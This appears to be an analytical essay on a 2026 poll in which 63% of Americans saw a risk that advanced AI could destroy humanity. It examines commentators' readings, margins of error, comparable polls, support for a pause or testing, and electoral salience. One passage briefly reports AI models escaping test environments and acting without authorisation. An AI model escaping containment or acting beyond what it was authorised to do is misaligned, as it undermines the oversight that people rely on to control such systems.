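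Reporting from the time suggests that Trump was not inclined to follow the polls. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026), published by Axios on 21 September, reported that Trump was at odds with voters on AI regulation, tariffs and the war with Iran. Axios wrote that "the worse his poll numbers get, the more he insists people agree with him" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Trump Takes Positions at Odds with Voters*). Zapler's article covers only the first days after the Politico poll, and Trump could have changed his mind by 29 September.

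In a similar account from late October, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump consumes ‘AI slop,’ lashes out at criticism* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Trump was dismissing unfavourable polls while his advisers prepared for losses in the midterms. This account is second-hand and concerns polls in general, so it is little evidence about AI policy. The advisers may also have taken the polls more seriously than Trump did.

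A president who followed the polls closely would have learned little from the 63% figure alone. On 14 September, Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) described how Harry Enten, CNN's data analyst, had already presented polling that showed Trump out of step with voters on AI. On 7 October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll, later than Politico's, in which most voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Most also wanted new regulations. If opinion did affect the White House, the combined effect of several such polls is a more plausible cause than any one of them.

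Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* on 15 September that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Axios called this the party's only silver lining in that survey. A Republican strategist who saw both this poll and Politico's that week could reasonably have concluded that voters were frightened of AI but did not yet blame Republicans for it.

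The accord has other explanations too. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been willing to let outsiders check their work since Amodei's call of 12 September, and the White House may simply have asked for what they were prepared to give. The summer's hacking incidents also gave the government a security reason to act. Public opinion may still have played a role, because the executives and officials were reading the same news as everyone else.

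The best evidence that a politician was thinking about public opinion is North Dakota Republican Kevin Cramer's remark to MS NOW that Trump's stance was "the least popular position in America". He was exaggerating, but this was plainly a judgement about voters, made less than two months before an election. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026), published the same day as Raw Story's account of that interview, suggests that other Republicans had noticed the same problem. Cramer named no poll in the quotation, and after Enten's segment on CNN he would not have needed Politico's poll to reach that conclusion.

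## How did commentators interpret the figure?

At least one prominent commentator cited the 63% figure directly, which no politician is known to have done. Josh Marshall, founder and editor-in-chief of the liberal politics site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the poll on the afternoon it came out. He took the figure as evidence of how Americans feel about AI and warned against using it to judge how dangerous AI is.

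### What Marshall took from the poll

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* opens with the figure, which Marshall paraphrases as 63% of Americans seeing at least a moderate risk that AI "means our species is toast". He notes that Republicans and Democrats differ little on this, as on data centres. He thinks majority opinion on the subject is unlikely to be "a good proxy for reality", but takes the number as a reminder of the "almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI", which ranges from hate to fear. He regards opposition to data centres as separate and even stronger.

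He is right about majority opinion, because few respondents could have checked for themselves whether advanced AI might destroy humanity, and many had probably just heard Jacob Coxon say so. Respondents who took Coxon's word for it added no evidence for his claim when they repeated it to Public First. The same is true of the 22% who saw little or no risk, some of whom may have just believed President Trump.

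The figure is weaker evidence of "depth", because a person can see a moderate risk in AI without hating it. Other polls do show negative views were common. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years of YouGov polling. In another poll that month, more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

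But people can expect AI to cause extinction without treating it as a top issue. In Jain's poll from around the start of June, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction and still left AI off that list, which is roughly nine in ten of those who expected it. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, so most of the 6% presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. People may have cared more by September, but the 63% figure doesn't measure that.

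Marshall's remark about the parties fairly summarizes this poll, in which Harris and Trump voters were ten points apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found a wider gap. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because YouGov grouped people by ideology instead of by vote and asked about concern. Still, the trend suggests the agreement Marshall noticed may not last.

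### One backlash or two?

Marshall called the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". The polling on data centres fits this reasonably well. According to Fortune (2026), opposition to a local data centre was at least 71% in both the Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, higher than for nuclear plants. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% were worried about rising electricity rates, a concern unrelated to extinction. In three separate trackers, opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, about six months before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused the shift.

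Mike Caulfield, who writes about argument and persuasion, had reached a similar view three weeks before the poll. In *Note on Masley's “I think the data center backlash*, Caulfield (2026) mostly agreed with the blogger Andy Masley that opponents of data centres mainly object to the centres themselves, not to AI or big technology companies. He attributed the opposition to how easily the story can be adapted. A reporter in a farming area can write about lost farmland, and one in a city about pollution or the housing that could have been built on the site. Data centres also had no existing place in party politics, which may help explain why both parties' voters turned against them.

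In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) described data centres, surveillance cameras and AI glasses as targets of one "mass opposition to big tech". He accused Silicon Valley of denying it.

Separate totals for the two opinions can't settle this. If 63% of adults see a serious risk of extinction and 71% oppose a local data centre, between 34% and 63% hold both views. If the views were unrelated, the overlap would be about 45% (0.63 × 0.71). An overlap close to 63% would favour Merchant, and one near 45% would favour Marshall and Caulfield. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and, ideally, allow for age and politics, which could themselves raise the overlap.

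Congress had some chance of passing a measure on electricity costs before the midterms. If Marshall is right, the measure might calm people who lived near data centres but would do nothing to reassure those who feared extinction.

### Marshall's view before the poll

On 11 September, five days before the poll came out, Marshall called extinction predictions "a big distraction" in Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* and said that whether they were true was "almost beside the point". He argued that they drew people into debating details, such as how a language model could make a deadly pathogen without human staff or trained robots in the laboratory, and away from the many ways AI could do great harm short of killing everyone. A reader from the field had told him that a war with AI systems, and perhaps humans, on both sides was more likely than a single rogue system wiping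 out humanity. The reader thought humans might well win but wasn't sure he would want to be one of the survivors.

Marshall nevertheless wanted oversight. He compared the situation to giving the Manhattan Project to a few private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first to build a bomb, no safety rules and no right for the government to inspect the work. A prize that large makes speed the overriding priority. This case for regulation doesn't depend on extinction, so he did not need the 63% figure to support it when the poll came out. On 16 September he used the figure only to describe the public mood.

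The public seems to share some of his priorities. Commenting on a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

I find "beside the point" hard to accept, though. Independent testing and government access would be worthwhile whether the worst outcome was a large cyberattack or the end of humanity, but a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice so much that only a very large danger could justify it. Talk of extinction also didn't clearly distract Congress that September, when several senators took the opportunity to promote bills on testing. The best example on Marshall's side is Mark Kelly's jobs bill.

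### An old belief system

After the poll, Marshall turned to the people giving the warnings. His 17 September piece in Talking Points Memo, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, concerns three overlapping communities with many members in the AI world. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and have long worried about AI. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Marshall cited a Wall Street Journal report that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. He said he lacked the background to judge the dangers of AI, but he considered the popular versions of these movements' ideas absurd, and the number of "AI doomers" who held them gave him "a lot of pause".

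On 6 October Marshall made the argument more precise in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Today's public debate is about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, but forecasts of extinction belong to a set of beliefs that "long predates" them. The people who first held these beliefs therefore can't have reached them by studying how the models behave. Marshall made a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats humans across most kinds of thinking. That idea is also older than the current models, and nobody has agreed on what would count as AGI or how we would know it had arrived. He called the beliefs about AI's potential and dangers "fantastical", though "not necessarily false".

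The best reply is that an idea's age does not settle whether it is true. Marshall partly concedes this. He wrote in September that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL is his abbreviation for the three movements). In the October post he accepts that some people are good at "seeing over the horizon", and mentions the physicists who realised early what relativity theory made possible. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin split uranium, and anyone who dismissed the bomb because the idea preceded the experiment would have been wrong.

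But the comparison with physics also helps Marshall. Szilard could draw on a well-tested theory and on measurements of how much energy an atomic nucleus holds. People who predicted an AI catastrophe twenty years ago had nothing comparable, so it was reasonable to give their forecasts less weight.

Since then, evidence has emerged that doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy, such as the models' escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. Someone who had never heard of rationalism could read the reports and ask how the models got out, what they did next and whether better safeguards would have stopped them. Whatever the definition of AGI, the incidents show that AI agents can act in ways nobody authorised, which critics could once dismiss as speculation, though they don't show that AI could destroy humanity. If someone predicted such behaviour years in advance, the early date counts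 slightly in their favour, because they could not have fitted the prediction to the evidence.

Marshall's argument is stronger against testimony. If many of the 1,000 or more AI company employees who signed the petition on pacing had read the same essays before they joined the industry, they were not independent witnesses, and a reader should be less impressed by their number. That is a reason to examine the evidence itself, but not to reject it because of who collected it.

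Other writers have argued over the same communities. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long essay dated the same day as the poll, the software engineer Duncan (2026) traced the rationalists' history through what he called "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science" and a fondness for autocracy. He thought this mattered because people from that community were now asking for the public's trust. His concern is fair when someone asks us to take their word for something, but it has little bearing on a claim that outsiders can check.

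*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, defends the movements against the critic Émile Torres. Torres groups them with several others under that acronym and considers their ideology dangerous. The article responds to the comparison with religion by saying that atheists have long looked for meaning and hope in improving the world, and that this is "not especially sinister". This is a reasonable defence of the people, but it doesn't make their forecasts more likely to be right.

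### Do AI leaders believe their own warnings?

Public First also asked respondents why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believe it, according to Anadolu Agency. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter chose neither.

These answers measure the leaders' reputation. Respondents had no access to what Dario Amodei or Sam Altman privately thinks, so even if the share had been 80% instead of half, we would know nothing more about either man. Evidence about their motives has to come from other sources, such as internal messages or what they do when acting on a warning would cost them money. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did is some evidence of sincerity. Its plan to sell shares to the public is a reason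 for caution, though it isn't clear that warning about deadly AI attracts investors.

The two answers are also compatible, since an executive can believe a warning and notice that it makes the company sound important. Neither answer, as Anadolu reports it, clearly covers some Republicans' suspicion of a money grab. The share of people who distrusted the warnings may therefore be higher than 26%.

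Marshall thinks the fears come from an old and strange belief system. If he is right, AI leaders who share those beliefs probably mean what they say, because people held the beliefs long before there were any chatbots to sell. His argument therefore counts against the marketing theory, though the leaders could still be sincere and wrong.

Landymore claimed more than the poll supports. He called the sceptics "a loud minority" and wrote that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and only about 50% thought the leaders were sincere, so at least 13% of all adults saw the risk without saying the leaders were sincere. Landymore also noted that 48% wanted a pause, a stronger measure than Amodei had asked for.

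### "Terrified", "fear" and "see risk"

The headlines turned the same answers into three different states of mind.

| Outlet | Wording of the headline | What respondents reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anadolu Agency | A majority "see risk" | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Common Dreams | 63% "fear" AI could end humanity | The same 63%, who rated a risk and not a feeling |
| Futurism | The majority are "now terrified" of AI | 37% chose one of the two strongest answers |

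Anadolu's wording is the most accurate. Common Dreams' use of "fear" is partly defensible, because the word sometimes means little more than "suspect", as when someone fears that it may rain, and because the headline kept the word "could". Even so, most readers would probably have taken it to mean that 63% of the country was afraid.

"Terrified" is much harder to defend. Even if everyone who answered "almost certain" or "significant" was terrified, which is a generous assumption, that would make only 37%. To reach a majority, about half of the people who chose "moderate" would also have to be terrified, which is an odd word for someone who picked the middle of a scale. "Now" is also a problem because it implies a change that a single poll can't show. His article begins more cautiously than its headline, with a majority "harboring some apocalyptic fears".

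### Conservative and pro-industry commentary

No known conservative or pro-industry commentary cites the poll, though some may well exist. Writers on that side had already responded to the wider alarm. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, complained of AI "hysteria" and objected that national news coverage of Coxon left out his very short time at Anthropic. The objection was a fair criticism of the coverage, but it did less to undermine the warning itself, which Evan Hubinger had backed.

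Two months before the poll, the conservative Daily Signal published *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash*, in which Miller (2026) blamed the industry for its own unpopularity and asked why the companies were doing nothing to explain their role to the public. Better explanations might help with data centres, where a company can answer questions about water use or electricity bills. They are less likely to lower the 63% figure, because by September the leading companies had already said at length that their technology might be extremely dangerous.

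## Does the figure support what was said with it?

The 63% figure is fairly good evidence that most Americans see a serious danger in AI, as long as "serious" doesn't mean "likely". It is weak evidence that they want the government to act, though other polls show that they do. It is almost no evidence that the issue will decide how they vote.

### Do most Americans see a serious danger?

Whether the figure supports the claim depends on the 26% who chose "moderate". Without them, the 63% falls to 37%, and excluding respondents who could not answer raises that only to about 44%. Anyone who says most Americans see a serious danger is therefore assuming that at least half of the "moderate" group had a serious danger in mind.

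Many of them probably did. If a surgeon warned of a moderate risk of death, most patients would call that serious because of what they could lose. Someone who put the chance of human extinction at 5% might choose "moderate", or even "small", and still consider it an emergency. But that argument depends on how bad the outcome would be, not on how likely it is.

Some respondents may also have chosen "moderate" because it was in the middle of the scale. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and finds that many people take a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 37% took the middle answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the size of the gap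 varied with the wording.

Other pollsters' figures also drop when only the strongest answer is counted. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. The 38% is almost exactly the share left in Public First's poll without the milder answer. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Only among Democrats did a majority choose that answer, even though the question covered AI's risks in general, including jobs and fraud.

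### What the margin of error leaves out

Sampling error is too small to cast doubt on either the 63% or the 37%. But Public First's 2.2-point margin of error is for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, and the real margin was probably wider.

The reason is weighting. CBS News (2026) questioned the same number of adults, 2,064, in a May poll with YouGov and published a margin of error of 2.7 points. The weights in that poll ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so one person's answer could count 50 times as much as another's. When a few people count for a lot, chance differences between them affect the result more.

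CBS estimates the margin, in percentage points, as 100 × √((1 + CV²)/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If all the weights were equal, CV would be zero and the margin would be 2.2 points. CBS gives rounded values of 1 for the mean of the weights and 0.8 for their standard deviation, which produce a margin of about 2.8, close to the published 2.7.

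The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, makes a similar allowance. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its survey of 2,140 adults, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of that size. For estimating a percentage, the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 adults.

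If Public First's weights varied about as much as those in the CBS poll, the range for the 63% figure would widen from 61–65% to roughly 60–66%, which is still a clear majority.

The larger unknown is who joins an online panel. CBS warns that its margin of error does not cover "potential selection bias in panel participation". People who volunteer for surveys may spend more time online than other people, which would have made them more likely to see Jacob Coxon's warning. They may also be less afraid of technology. Weighting by age or education would not correct either difference.

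Recruiting people at random reduces this problem without removing it. AP-NORC recruits this way, but its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for that month's survey, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or to answer. The people who respond could differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

Still, the panel would have to be off by 13 points for the majority in the Politico poll to disappear. Pollsters who recruit respondents in other ways also report majorities worried about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers for a survey in May. If it used the same method in September, a skewed online panel cannot explain its 73% figure from that month.

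### Other polls on the same fear

Several pollsters have asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, but each question below is different. The October 2025 result comes from Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, which lists the statements that YouGov put to respondents for Yahoo. The October 2026 result comes from *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a summary of a Reuters/Ipsos poll by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

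| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
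| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October 2026 | Registered voters | Whether they worry that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |

A CBS News poll from the week of the Politico results asked about harm to people rather than the end of humanity. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

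There is no good reason to believe that fear halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September, though the results might suggest it. The Argument questioned registered voters and Yahoo's pollsters questioned all adults, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap between two questions about likelihood. The wording and the answer choices probably matter more.

In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. They may have meant only that each was possible, or they may have tended to agree with whatever statement came next. Either way, the 53% who called the destruction of humanity "likely" may have meant something closer to Public First's "moderate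 risk" than to a firm expectation.

Comparing two polls can mislead even when their questions look almost identical, because the answer options may differ. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of adults said so in February (this figure is unrelated to Politico's 63%). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Together, these figures suggest that opinion barely changed in seven months, despite the warnings. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Excluding them raises Pew's share to 75%, and concern then appears to have fallen by 11 points.

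A better way to look for a trend is to compare responses to the same question from the same pollster over time. In September, 53% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence that September's warnings did not greatly change Americans' overall opinion of AI, though the question isn't about extinction, and people may have become more afraid of catastrophe without changing their answer.

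### Do they want the government to act?

Of the Politico poll's known questions, the one about pausing AI development came closest to policy. Anadolu Agency reports that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Landymore also reports what share of each candidate's voters wanted development to continue.

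| Group | Pause | Continue | Neither answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 40% | 16% |

The 17-point lead for a pause among all adults is far too large to be sampling error, although the 48% who supported one were not a majority. Among Trump voters, the lead was only four points. If the sample included about 650 of them, the margin of error on that lead would be about seven points, so we can't tell which answer Trump voters as a whole preferred. The two parties' voters were much closer on the risk than on what to do about it.

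At least 15% of all adults saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause, since 63% saw that much risk and 48% wanted to pause. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that China would carry on regardless.

The question also combined opinions that people might hold separately. Respondents who chose the pause also had to accept that AI was already good enough and that the reason to stop was to reduce risk. People who wanted a pause to save jobs, or who wanted development to slow down but not stop, had no answer that exactly matched their view.

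Slowing AI development is popular when pollsters offer it as an option. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The September CBS poll also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. Some of the 48% in the Politico poll would therefore probably have chosen a slowdown if they could.

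Different wording can also raise support for a pause. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven", and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Because these shares add up to well over 100%, many respondents must have supported both. Unlike Quinnipiac's respondents, they apparently didn't have to choose between the two. The institute had an interest in a high number, but its description of the pause may be enough to explain the result, because few people want to say that companies should go ahead before showing that a product is safe.

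Support for a halt ranges from 30% to almost two-thirds, depending on the question, and none of these numbers measures support for a bill. As Anadolu reports it, Public First's question did not mention Congress, so some respondents may have wanted companies to stop voluntarily. It also did not say how long a pause would last, which systems it would cover, who would enforce it or what would happen if other countries refused to join.

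The proposals in Congress differ on those details. Mark Kelly's jobs bill would not pause anything. Bernie Sanders' bill would go much further than a pause by permanently banning superintelligence, but it would let companies keep improving weaker systems. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted government testing while development continued. A respondent who favoured a pause could consistently oppose all three, and one who wanted development to continue could support the testing. To measure support for any of these bills, a pollster would have to describe the bill to respondents, including its costs and preferably the main argument against it.

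Quinnipiac came closer to doing this when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development"; 86% were in favour and 9% opposed. Unlike a general question about whether safety matters, this one mentioned a drawback. If both polls are roughly right, at least 17% of adults want companies to keep building advanced AI and also to meet such standards. The politicians promoting mandatory testing could cite the 86% with more justification than the 63%.

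The figure still leaves room for disagreement about what the standards should require and who should write them. "Requiring" suggests a law, but some respondents might have been satisfied with the outside auditors that companies accepted voluntarily under the White House accord.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October asked about the government more directly. IBTimes' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. Among registered voters, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. According to 商傳媒, about a third of Republicans agreed with the criticism of the administration. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that about 8 in 10 adults in a late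 September AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Together, these polls are strong evidence that Americans want rules for AI, though many doubt that the government will make good ones. In the CBS poll in May, 67% thought that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people used AI appropriately. This view was less common among Republicans (47%), whose party held the White House, than among Democrats (80%). Americans also distrusted the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which makes it hard to persuade the public that the companies should regulate themselves instead.

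The polls also suggest that people want protection from AI risks other than extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried about losing control of it. AP-NORC's respondents thought protecting workers was about as important as keeping AI under human control. These results make Kelly's decision to concentrate on jobs look better than the Politico poll alone does. The 84% is much higher than the 27% in Gallup's August survey, partly because it is easier to see a threat to workers in general than to fear for your own job. But a politician who wants to help workers can reasonably appeal to both concerns.

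Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents causing harm on their own. Rules against misuse, such as limits on AI help with weapons or hacking, might therefore increase public confidence more than rules aimed only at systems that escape control.

### Will AI decide their votes?

A candidate could not tell from the 63% figure how many votes a promise to regulate AI would win. Neither Anadolu nor Landymore mentions a question in the Politico poll about how respondents would vote or how important AI was to them. The poll also sampled from all adults, many of whom don't vote in midterm elections.

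Jain's poll for The Argument did measure importance, and only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. People tend to vote on problems they can already feel, such as prices, and on problems they think a politician can solve. That may explain why so few chose AI even though many of them thought extinction likely.

On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Some voters who named the economy may have been thinking partly of AI and jobs, but probably very few were thinking of extinction.

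Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries a great deal about AI, said that AI was important but was not the issue most Americans cared about most, and that it shouldn't be, according to 商傳媒.

An issue can decide someone's vote only if it also gives them a reason to prefer one candidate. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party would do a good job, Labow reports. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error. A voter who feared extinction but saw no difference between the parties on AI would have had to choose for some other reason or not vote.

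AI could still have affected some races through local concerns. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters supported limits on building data centres, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans. The Associated Press report in Fortune described data centres as prominent in major races before the midterms. Candidates can disagree about specific decisions, such as whether to approve a particular site. But a vote against a data centre is poor evidence that the voter fears human extinction.

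The strongest argument that AI might yet decide elections is that an issue's importance can change suddenly. In a discussion of The Argument's results, Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, also in the discussion, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care as much about AI.

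Jain thought it was too early to know the political effects and said anyone who claimed to know them was lying. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came three months after that poll, so the 6% may have risen by November. To find out, a pollster would need to repeat the question about voters' top two issues.
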